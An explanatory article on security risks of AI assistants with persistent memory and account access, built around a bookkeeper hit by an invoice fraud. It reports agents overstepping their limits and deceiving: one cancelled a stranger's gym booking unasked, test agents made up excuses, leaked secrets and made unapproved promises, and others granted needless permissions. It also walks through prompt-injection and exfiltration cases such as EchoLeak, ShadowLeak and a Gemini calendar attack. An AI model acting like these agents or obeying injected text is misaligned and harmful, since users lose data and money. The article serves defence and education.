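# Security risks of AI assistants that remember across sessions and act in users' accounts

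## What these assistants are, and why a user's mistake costs more

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In early versions, users could reread old chats, but nothing in them affected later conversations, and the assistant usually could not access the user's email or files.

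Both limits have largely gone. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, and the main assistants now have persistent memory, meaning they store information in one session and can use it in later ones. They can also read and act in connected accounts (the user's own email, calendar, file store, shop or bank). People no longer have to explain their job to the software in every session, and it can file a document instead of describing how to file it. But small mistakes can now have effects beyond the conversation. Someone who asked an early chatbot to summarise a fraudulent email got a misleading summary at worst. The same request can now leave a false entry in the assistant's memory or a wrong account number in a company's books, and the user may not notice either error.

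### Model, context window, tools and accounts

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are typically a word or part of one. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Anything that directly influences an answer must be in the context window, which is the set of tokens that the surrounding software gives the model at that moment. The window usually holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. Each new session starts with a new window.

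The model produces only text, so it needs tools to act. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software can run, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software runs the operation and adds the result to the context window, where it may prompt the next request. Developers call an assistant that works through a series of these steps an agent.

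The tools act on accounts that the user connects. To connect one, the user signs in with the account provider, such as Google, which grants the assistant a permission scope. This is the set of operations the assistant may perform, such as reading mail but not sending it. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes searching a connected service for a file, summarising a document and, with some apps, creating or updating information. A separate setting, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", controls when ChatGPT asks the user before acting. People easily confuse this setting with the permission scope. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing the setting affects only when the assistant asks; the account stays connected and the provider's grant stays in force.

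### What an assistant stores, and which program writes it

Memory sits outside the model, in a store that the software writes to and reads from. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set the process out in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first line, M is the current store and U is what the user submits, including any attached email or document. The writing function W picks out something to keep, and the store grows to M′. In the second line, which describes a later session, the user submits a new request U′, the retrieval function R selects entries that seem relevant to it, and the model G generates the answer y from the request and those entries. The model no longer has the original email in this session, only what W kept from it.

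Stored entries differ in kind. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory into three types:

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, for instance that a certain supplier sends its invoice on the first of the month.
- Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out: last March the assistant matched the invoices against the ledger in a certain way, and it worked.
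- Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, such as how this office pays a supplier. The assistant loads the sequence and carries it out, so an error here goes straight into action.

Other authors use terms from psychology for much the same division. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes episodic memory as "what happened", semantic memory as "what is known" and procedural memory as "how to act".

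One type of memory can also become another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles customer returns and records each request as a separate event. After hundreds of requests, the agent may infer a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement, and apply it to the next customer. This step usually relies on developers' hand-written rules or a language model's periodic summaries, both of which the paper describes as fragile and hard to validate. A false record of a single event can therefore become a general policy.

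Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish two ways of writing memories. In one, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In the other, a separate program, the memory manager, monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Mem0, a memory system for developers, works this second way. ChatGPT has used both approaches. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's original "saved memories" came only from the live conversation and depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip in July. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, now builds a picture of the user from many past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics as the user chats, though a few organisations still have an older version that rewrites a summary every 24 hours.

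Users who type "remember this" know that a memory now exists, but they may never see the assistant save one in the background. Those background memories can also draw on more sources than many people would guess. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps such as Gmail as a possible source, depending on plan and region, and strangers wrote much of what is in a Gmail inbox.

### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

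In prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content (text or images from anyone other than the user or the provider), and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The content can be an email, a web page, a shared document or a job applicant's CV. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the cause by comparison with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps them apart. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and predicts the next token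 from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give real instructions priority or by marking off untrusted content, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever rule attacks out.

### The ordinary mistakes

Most of what goes wrong starts with something a reasonable person does on a normal working day.

- Connecting too much. The user links a whole mailbox, with permission to send, for a job that needed read access to one folder.
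- Asking for a summary of hostile content. A summary feels like the safest request there is, yet it puts the stranger's text into the context window.
- Clicking a link that pre-fills a request. Some assistants accept web addresses that carry a ready-written request, so the click opens a session with another person's words in the place where the user's own belong.
- Giving a vague instruction. "Sort out my inbox" leaves the assistant to settle which messages to answer, archive or delete.
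- Approving the wrong action. An approval prompt, the request to allow or refuse an action before it happens, can display the action accurately while the user misreads its effect. The result is mistaken authorisation: permission that the user would have refused on a correct view of the matter.
- Leaving an old permission or memory in place. A standing permission outlives the task for which the user gave it, and a stored fact can go out of date without anyone attacking anything. OpenAI's own example is a ChatGPT that still suggests takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home.

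These mistakes tend to do harm when two or more combine. A hostile email does little harm if the assistant has no access to anything, and a broad permission may go unused for a year until such an email arrives.

### One invoice email, four assistants

Suppose a small firm pays a supplier £4,000 a month. A fraudster emails the firm's bookkeeper an invoice, with a polite note saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving the new account details. The bookkeeper has forty other messages to get through and asks an AI assistant to summarise this one.

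The fraud needs only a false statement in plain English, not prompt injection, because a faithful summary will repeat the statement. A more ambitious fraudster might add instructions for the assistant to save the new details or change a record. What happens next depends on how the bookkeeper has set up the assistant.

**Neither memory nor account access.** She pastes the email into a chat and reads in the assistant's summary that the supplier has new bank details. She may believe it, and may even be a little more likely to than if she had read the original, because a summary can leave out the odd sender address that would have made her pause. But she has to make any payment herself, in her bank's own software, and the assistant carries nothing into later sessions. If she rings the supplier before paying, the false details do no harm.

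**If the assistant only has memory**, it stores a note that the supplier has changed banks. Claude's note should omit the account number, because Anthropic excludes financial account numbers from memory even when the user asks for them to be saved, but the false claim alone can do harm. When the genuine invoice arrives next month, the bookkeeper asks in a new session whether the bank details look right, and the assistant, relying on the note, can tell her that they are out of date. She still has to make the transfer herself, which gives her another chance to catch the error, but by then a month has passed since she read the fraudster's email, which contained the warning signs. Deleting the old chat may not help, because both ChatGPT and Claude can keep a separate memory after the conversation that produced it is gone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory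 "silently authoritative", meaning that the assistant later treats a passing exchange as established knowledge.

**Account access only.** Here the assistant has no memory but can work in her mailbox, the spreadsheet of suppliers and a payment service. If she asks for a summary of an email, the assistant should only summarise it. However, if the email contains injected instructions, or if she typed something looser, such as "deal with this invoice", the assistant may change the supplier's row in the spreadsheet, confirm the change to the sender and prepare a payment. It may ask for her approval, but a bookkeeper who has just read that the bank details changed has every reason to click "Allow". The assistant keeps nothing after the session closes, but the fraudster's account number stays in the spreadsheet, where few people would think to look for an assistant's mistake. Colleagues who have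 never used the assistant will then pay that account.

When an assistant has both memory and account access, it summarises the email and stores the false note in the first week, and nothing else happens. A month later the genuine invoice arrives and triggers a task that the bookkeeper set up in the summer to prepare payment for each new invoice. The assistant retrieves the note, finds the fraudster's email in the mailbox, and fills in the supposedly current bank details from it. Anyone who inspects only that day's events will find no attack, because the invoice and its sender are real and the bookkeeper created the task herself for good reason. Personal data is also at risk. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) concludes that theft of valuable personal data is feasible where an agent has both persistent memory and access to outside data.

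### Reach, duration and reversibility

These outcomes differ in how many accounts the mistake reaches, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo its effects. Together, these three factors determine most of the harm a mistake does. In the table, "reach" is the number of accounts in which the assistant itself can read or change something.

| The assistant has | Reach | Duration | Reversibility |
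|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | One session | Nothing to undo unless the bookkeeper pays |
| Memory only | None directly; any later chat about the supplier | Until someone removes the note | Easy for the note, doubtful for payments she makes because of it |
| Access only | Mailbox, spreadsheet, payment service | One session for the assistant; longer for records it changed | Easy for the spreadsheet, hard for a sent email or payment |
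| Both | The same three accounts, repeatedly | Until someone removes the note and corrects every record | Harder with each payment |

What an assistant can reach depends far more on what the user connected than on what the user asked for. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets through can do the worst that direct access to the assistant's tools would allow. By that rule, the bookkeeper who wanted a three-line summary put her mailbox, supplier records and payment service at risk. Access to a mailbox can also open accounts that the user never connected, because many other services send their password resets there. Assistants' reach has been growing, too. Since 28 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), people can have their personal and work inboxes in a single ChatGPT conversation, and the permission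 that OpenAI requests for Gmail and Calendar goes well beyond reading. Memory extends that reach further. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude's chat and Cowork, its agent for carrying out tasks, now share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. A false note from a casual conversation can therefore turn up in a piece of delegated work.

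Duration runs until the last copy of the error stops having any effect, which may be well after the user thinks the problem is solved. To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up, then to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The summary is incomplete by design, so a fact missing from it may still be saved. In the bookkeeper's case, one request for a summary loses the firm £4,000 if the supplier chases its missing payment within the month, or £12,000 if the supplier is slow to complain and the false note survives three payment runs.

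Whether an action can be undone depends on the particular action, not on whether it reads or writes data. Changing a spreadsheet cell is a write, but most spreadsheets can restore the old value in seconds. Reading a confidential email and passing its contents to an outsider may change nothing in the account, but the disclosure can't be undone. Bank transfers fall in between, since a bank may recover the money if the customer reports the fraud before the money is moved again. OpenAI uses a similar test, under which an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending messages and making purchases.

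Payments are also where companies most consistently keep a human confirmation step. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's connected-apps page described plugins that let users review and confirm transactions such as asset trades, which the financial provider would then carry out. The October version omits this passage. Thurrott (2026) reported that Google's Spark agent always needs human validation for online payments and other sensitive actions. Confirmation would help the bookkeeper only if she doubted the account number, and by the time the payment comes up, the assistant has already told her that the number is right.

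### When nobody is watching

Fourth, a mistake can do more harm because these assistants can act while the user is away. Early chatbots did nothing between messages, so the user was present for everything. Spark keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives or when something happens in Slack (a workplace chat service) or GitHub (a site where programmers store code). In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a journalist set up such a task and stopped checking email. The journalist made the trigger broad so that ChatGPT could judge each message by its contents. Any incoming email could therefore start a run, including one from a stranger.

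A user who is away can't notice something odd and press stop, which is the easiest safeguard. Approval prompts restore part of this protection. OpenAI's event-triggered tasks, for example, pause when an action needs the user's consent. But an action that a standing permission already covers needs no new consent, so the task would probably not pause for it. And when the bookkeeper gets her ninth prompt of the day on her phone at seven in the evening, she will give it less attention than she gave the first.

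## Choosing which accounts to connect and with what permissions

When the assistant runs a task while the bookkeeper is at home, it can use only the accounts she has connected and, in most of them, only the operations she has allowed. She chooses both during setup, often in a hurry to try the assistant, and may never review them.

### From the consent screen to the token

Suppose she connects the firm's Gmail account. When she clicks "Connect", the assistant's software sends her browser to a Google page, where she signs in, so the assistant never receives her password. Google then shows a consent screen that names the company behind the assistant and lists the permission scopes it has requested. Some providers let her untick individual items, while others make her accept or refuse the whole list. If she agrees, Google issues the assistant's software a token, a string of characters that the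 software attaches to later requests as proof of her permission.

She has to do this only once because of the token. Providers commonly issue an access token, which expires after about an hour, and a refresh token, which the software exchanges for a new access token when needed. The refresh token can keep working for months, whether or not she opens the assistant, until she or the provider cancels it.

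Gmail checks the token on every request and compares the operation with the scope. If the scope covers only reading, Gmail will refuse to send a message, even if a malicious email led the model to try. A scope is therefore a firmer limit than any instruction to the model, because text from a stranger that influences the model has no effect on Gmail's check.

Scopes don't always match the access a user wants to give, though. The assistant's maker decides which ones to request, and the provider decides what each one covers. Gmail has a read-only scope but none for a single folder, and the scope that lets software write drafts also lets it send them. A bookkeeper who wants the assistant to write drafts but not send them has to rely on the assistant's own settings. Google Drive has a narrower scope that covers only files the user opens or creates with the app. Where no suitable scope exists,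 the bookkeeper can change what the account contains. For example, suppliers could send their invoices to a separate mailbox, and she could connect that one rather than the mailbox that receives her password resets.

### An assistant in a logged-in browser

Some assistants skip the consent screen and operate a browser in which the user has already signed in. When a user signs in, a website normally stores a session cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to identify the user. The browser sends the same cookie whether the user or the assistant clicks a button. The site never issued the assistant its own permissions, so no scope limits what it can do. In a logged-in mailbox, the assistant can read, send and delete email, and it can also turn on automatic forwarding in the settings.

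Any limits have to come from elsewhere. The assistant's maker can block certain sites or require confirmation before a purchase, and a bank can ask for a code from the user's phone before it moves money. The user can set up a separate browser profile, signed in only to the site that the task needs. Programmers are no longer the only people who give agents this kind of access. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), "normal people" began letting agents control web browsers, manage calendars, and read and write files at the beginning of 2026.

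### The confused deputy

With either arrangement, the account provider receives a valid request from the bookkeeper's assistant. She may have asked for exactly that action, the assistant may have misunderstood her, or a sentence in a fraudster's email may have prompted the request. The provider can't tell which of these happened because the request looks the same in all three cases.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, drawing on a case involving a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held a company's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote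 the bills. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

A stronger password or a second login step would not help the bookkeeper here, since the fraudster never logs in. The provider can reliably refuse only actions outside the permissions she has granted the assistant, so her security depends largely on which ones she combines.

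### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs untrusted content to get instructions to the assistant, private data to steal, and external communication to send that data out. Connecting a single email account can give an assistant all three.

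Stolen data can leave by inconspicuous routes. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. The address can contain the stolen text, so whoever runs the site receives it.

He dismisses products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, and tells users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. His list of more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, gives this advice some support. The makers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they did not find a way to make the model ignore the hostile text.

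In October 2025 Meta published a similar rule for developers, the *Agents Rule of Two*. Under the rule, as reprinted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

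Willison's version is about data theft, but the bookkeeper's firm can lose £4,000 without any data leaving it if the assistant changes one account number in the supplier spreadsheet. Meta's version covers that case because it includes the phrase "change state".

The rule has two weaknesses for an assistant like hers. The accompanying diagram overstates safety by labeling every pair of properties "Safe". An assistant that can only read her email and files has just two of the properties, yet it can still repeat the fraudster's false claim in a summary. The rule also applies only "within a session", which is a problem once an assistant has persistent memory. One session can read her email and store the fraudster's claim in a note, and a later session can read the note and prepare payments, without either session breaking the rule. If strangers' text can influence what the assistant stores, the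 user should treat the memory as untrusted content too.

### Counting the bookkeeper's combinations

Suppose the bookkeeper connects four accounts with full access, to an assistant that cannot browse the web.

| Account | Private data | Text from strangers | Ways to send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Correspondence, password resets | Any incoming message | Send, forward, delete |
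| Calendar | Meetings and who attends them | Invitations | Invite an outsider, with text in the event |
| Files | Supplier list, contracts | Documents that other people shared | Edit a file, share it with an outsider |
| Payments | Balances, past payments | None, apart from short payment references | Pay someone |

Four accounts hold private data, three bring in text from strangers (not counting payment references), and four let the assistant send or change something. Taking one from each column gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 risky combinations. For example, an instruction in a calendar invitation could lead the assistant to email a contract to an outsider.

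Disconnecting the payment service, which would be many people's instinct, removes the most alarming single outcome but leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If the bookkeeper instead keeps all four accounts connected but removes write access from every one, the last factor and the product both fall to zero. Restoring write access to the calendar alone brings back 12 combinations. The count doesn't measure probability, since an attacker needs only one combination that works, but it shows why removing one ingredient everywhere achieves more than removing one account.

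The count of zero for a read-only setup also depends on the assistant staying off the web. If it can open web addresses, it gains a new source of strangers' text and a way to send data out, and the count rises to 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. Many assistants search the web by default, so the bookkeeper would also have to check that setting.

Read-only access makes the assistant less useful. It can still find an invoice, summarise forty messages, compare the bank details on a bill with those in the ledger, and write a reply in the chat window. It can't send the reply, accept a meeting, update the supplier's row or prepare the monthly payment. The bookkeeper has to copy text across and make each change herself, and the automatic task she set up in the summer stops working. This is a small loss for someone who mainly wants help with reading, but someone who bought the assistant to clear routine work loses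 most of what they paid for.

A compromise is to split the work between two assistants. One reads email but cannot change anything. The other prepares payments from a supplier list that only staff can edit, and never opens the mailbox. Neither has all three ingredients, as long as they do not share a memory.

### A way out that no user could have closed

Users can count only the routes they know about. In September 2026 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reported a channel between separate ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment that should have no contact with other customers' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the containers all fetched software packages from the same internal service, which let any container attach notes to a package. A container belonging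 to a different account could read the notes moments later.

An attacker could leave notes containing instructions in one account and collect the results there. The victim's session first had to receive a prompt, or open a shared conversation, that told the assistant to check the notes. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session, while still answering the victim's ordinary question. OpenAI has closed the channel. TechRadar's account describes a demonstration by researchers and mentions no real victims.

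The flaw was OpenAI's, and the bookkeeper could not have found it on any settings page. It would have worked even against a mailbox connected with read-only access, because the attacker did not use Gmail to send the data out. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a separate hidden route from the same kind of container to the public internet. Removing write access is still worth doing, but only leaving an account unconnected protects it from undiscovered routes.

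### How much access people grant

The most detailed figures come from an interested party. Menlo Ventures (2025) describes itself as a venture capital firm investing in AI, so it gains if people believe that consumers are adopting agents quickly. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes the firm's 2026 consumer report on what people have let agents use:

| Type of account or software | Share who have given agents access |
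|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browser | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendar | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

The quotation leaves out the survey question, the sample size and the group that the percentages describe. The previous year's edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,031 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult and weighted the answers to match the population. Menlo may have done the same in 2026, but 36% is unlikely to mean 36% of all adults, because *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI. The Menlo percentages make more sense as shares of the people who already use agents.

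Even that is uncertain, because surveys differ widely in who they count as a user. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of 2,026 US adults use an agent at least weekly for a personal task. SEON sells fraud prevention, so it has reasons to publicise worries about agents. Respondents in the two surveys presumably understood the word "agent" differently.

The surveys agree more on which accounts people withhold. In SEON's survey, 34% would share calendar access with an agent and 15% would share financial information. In July to September 2026, PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt* found that 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% a year earlier. Reluctance about money is sensible, but people who withhold their bank account while freely connecting their email are less protected than they may think. Email alone has all three elements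 of the trifecta, and an assistant in a logged-in browser may reach the bank account even if the user never connected it.

### When nobody is attacking

An assistant with more access than its task needs can also do harm in an office where everyone is honest. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company on Slack in which four employees leave their personal agents to settle who does which job. Each agent controls its employee's Slack account and calendar and can read that employee's private messages. The agents of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, learn from these messages that both women refuse to work with their colleague Bob because of repeated harassment. One of the two has to be paired with him. The agents have broad instructions to handle the staffing without waiting for approval, and another agent keeps pressing anyone who turns down a job for the actual reason.

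The main test ran seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ten times each, giving 140 agents that acted for Alice or Carol. All of them had a standing instruction not to reveal or hint at anything shared privately, yet 41 (29%) disclosed that the employee they acted for wanted to avoid Bob, mostly in a channel that Bob could read. Without that instruction, 99 (71%) disclosed it, and with a strong and specific one, 2 (1%) did.

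So a well-written instruction protected this secret almost completely, but protected another less well. Alice and Carol were also badly prepared for the job that did not involve Bob, and 23 agents (16%) revealed this even under the strong instruction. The share of agents that said nothing deceptive also fell, from 38% with no confidentiality instruction to 21% with the strong one, as agents made up or borrowed more respectable reasons for refusing the job.

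Agents also made promises that no employee had approved. Taraz and colleagues tested nine models, including two closed ones, and 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour, such as reviewing her work or handing over a project. Claude Opus 5 agents did so in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol agents in none, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

These rates come from one scenario, designed so that an agent could not be honest, discreet and successful at the same time, and the paper does not claim that they hold elsewhere. The effect of access is easier to generalise. An agent that could read only the calendar and the job list would have had no secret to reveal, but it also would not have known to keep Alice away from Bob, and might have paired them because she was better prepared for that job. The private messages contained information that the agent needed for the task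 but could also leak, which is why "grant only what the task needs" can be hard advice to follow.

A real case from August 2026 partly prompted the work of Taraz and colleagues. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through a part of the booking system that lacked proper security. He had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it. Choosing scopes carefully would not have helped, because the gym's system did not enforce any limit.

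An agent may also widen its own access as it works. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested this on Android phones. Four models worked through 67 ordinary tasks in five apps, and a pop-up requested a permission at the third step of each task. Some requests were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm, while others were not, such as microphone access for the clock app so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Each model ran each task once at each of four levels of request, for a total of 1,072 trials.

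The models often clicked "Allow" on permissions that the task did not need: Gemini in 69.2% of trials, Qwen in 56.1%, Doubao in 26.8% and GPT-5 in 25.6%. No attacker was involved, and the pop-ups openly displayed the reasons for the requests. The decision also depended on what the agent was doing. Qwen granted one odd request from the calendar app in 13 of 14 trials while working in the calendar, but in none of 10 trials while working in a music app.

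Telling the models to be stricter reduced unneeded grants, but it also made them refuse permissions their tasks required. With a four-step checklist that ended in denying anything not strictly necessary, unneeded grants fell to between 0% and 1.5%, while necessary grants fell from between 68% and 100% to between 16% and 53%. A single-sentence reminder worked better for Gemini, with unneeded grants down to 22.7% and necessary ones still at 94%, but it halved GPT-5's necessary grants.

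The pop-ups were artificial and newer models have since come out, so the exact rates may be out of date. The researchers suggest taking the decision away from the agent that is trying to finish the task and giving it to separate software, which would approve clearly harmless requests and refer the rest to the user. They have not tested this design.

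## Letting the assistant read text written by strangers

The assistant has to read what other people write, however carefully the bookkeeper chooses its permissions, because that is most of what a mailbox or shared folder contains. To summarize her forty messages, the assistant has to load all forty into its context window.

### How an email turns into an action

Most published injections follow a similar course. An attacker places text where the assistant will eventually read it, such as in an email to a bookkeeper. Some days later, the bookkeeper asks, "What do we need to pay this week?" The software searches her mailbox and copies the matching messages, including the attacker's, into the context window. If the attacker has chosen the words well, the model requests a tool call that she never asked for, such as a search for password resets. The software runs the search with her permissions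 and adds the result to the window, and another tool call sends it to the attacker. The model then answers her question about bills, possibly correctly. An injection can also save something to memory for later sessions, but the whole attack described here can happen in a single session.

The user sees the assistant's answer and little else. Many products keep a record of tool calls, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these records are too long and complex for people to check effectively. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a fake marketing email lead the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

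### Three cases in working products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's work email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found an attack, known as EchoLeak, that could make Copilot leak their contents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe each stage of the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker emails an employee a message that reads like a normal business request, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions in the email, and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential details. The employee's chat window automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

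Two more safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most. The attack could have exposed anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

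*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack called ShadowLeak, in which an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search a connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address, and visit that address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might not have shown any trace of it.

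In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a similar problem in Google's Gemini. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asks Gemini, for example, whether they have any meetings on Tuesday, it reads the day's events, including the invitation. The Hacker News reports that Gemini then writes a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gives the user a harmless reply. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker can read the new event.

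Google used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed the ones in Miggo Security's calendar invitations because their wording looked innocuous, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google had already added defences after another company, SafeBreach, demonstrated an attack through calendar invitations in August 2025, and it has since blocked Miggo's attack too. Miggo's attack needed Gemini to create an event, so giving Gemini read-only access to the calendar would have prevented data from leaking this way.

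The third case involves Manus, an AI agent that can work in a user's Gmail. Salt Labs, a security research group, first sent it an email with an openly malicious instruction, which Manus recognised and warned the user about. The researchers then sent a small piece of code disguised in an obscure notation. TechRadar reports that Manus ran the code on its server while trying to work out what the email contained, and warned the user only afterwards. The user only had to let Manus read the email. The code was harmless, so the test showed that a stranger could run code on Manus's server, but it did not steal anyone's mail. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the method no longer works.

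### Whether the user made a mistake

In ordinary phishing, the victim usually does something that workplace training warns against, such as typing a password into an unfamiliar site. The people in these cases would have asked about Tuesday's meetings or a work project, which is what the makers sell their assistants for. Many researchers therefore reject the label "user error". Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, blames the integration itself because Gemini "automatically ingests and interprets event data to be helpful", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames Microsoft's settings for EchoLeak.

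Both official vulnerability records also list EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although nothing happens until somebody asks Copilot a question. Their maintainers evidently count asking the question as normal operation rather than user interaction.

Users and their employers make some of the important choices, such as which accounts to connect and how broadly to word a request. A bookkeeper who types "deal with this invoice" gives the model more room to act than one who asks for the amount due. But nobody can reasonably tell users to avoid summarising hostile emails, because they would have to read each email first to find out whether it was hostile, and would then no longer need the summary.

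### Emails written for two readers

Fraudsters have started to target AI assistants as well as their users. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targets both in the same email, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment for the user, with the password in the message, and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent in a summary. A user who had ignored the email might then go back and open it.

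Another of Barracuda's examples is nearly identical to the bookkeeper's case. An invoice email contained hidden text instructing the summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change the supplier's payment details. The report is evidence that criminals are trying this, but it doesn't show how often an office will encounter it, because Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

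Barracuda recommends, among other measures, stripping hidden text from an email before it reaches the assistant. The user loses almost nothing, since she would not have read that text. But this would not have caught the EchoLeak email, which got past Microsoft's filter because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague.

### How often attacks succeed

The best recent results for any assistant come from a test that its maker paid for, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts on each model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

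| Model | Review of actions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (Full Access) | 19.03% |

Auto mode and Auto-review both use automated action review, in which software allows or blocks each proposed action in the user's place. OpenAI's version seems to have made a large difference, since successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720. The test can't show much about Anthropic's version, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without review, and a drop from two to none could easily be luck.

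The test's design, as well as its sponsor, makes the comparison between companies uncertain. The testers had optimised their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. This could have hurt the newer Claude models, if attacks carry over best within a family, or helped them, if Anthropic had since fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. The testers also gave both agents the same custom browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, so it may have been hurt more by their absence. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

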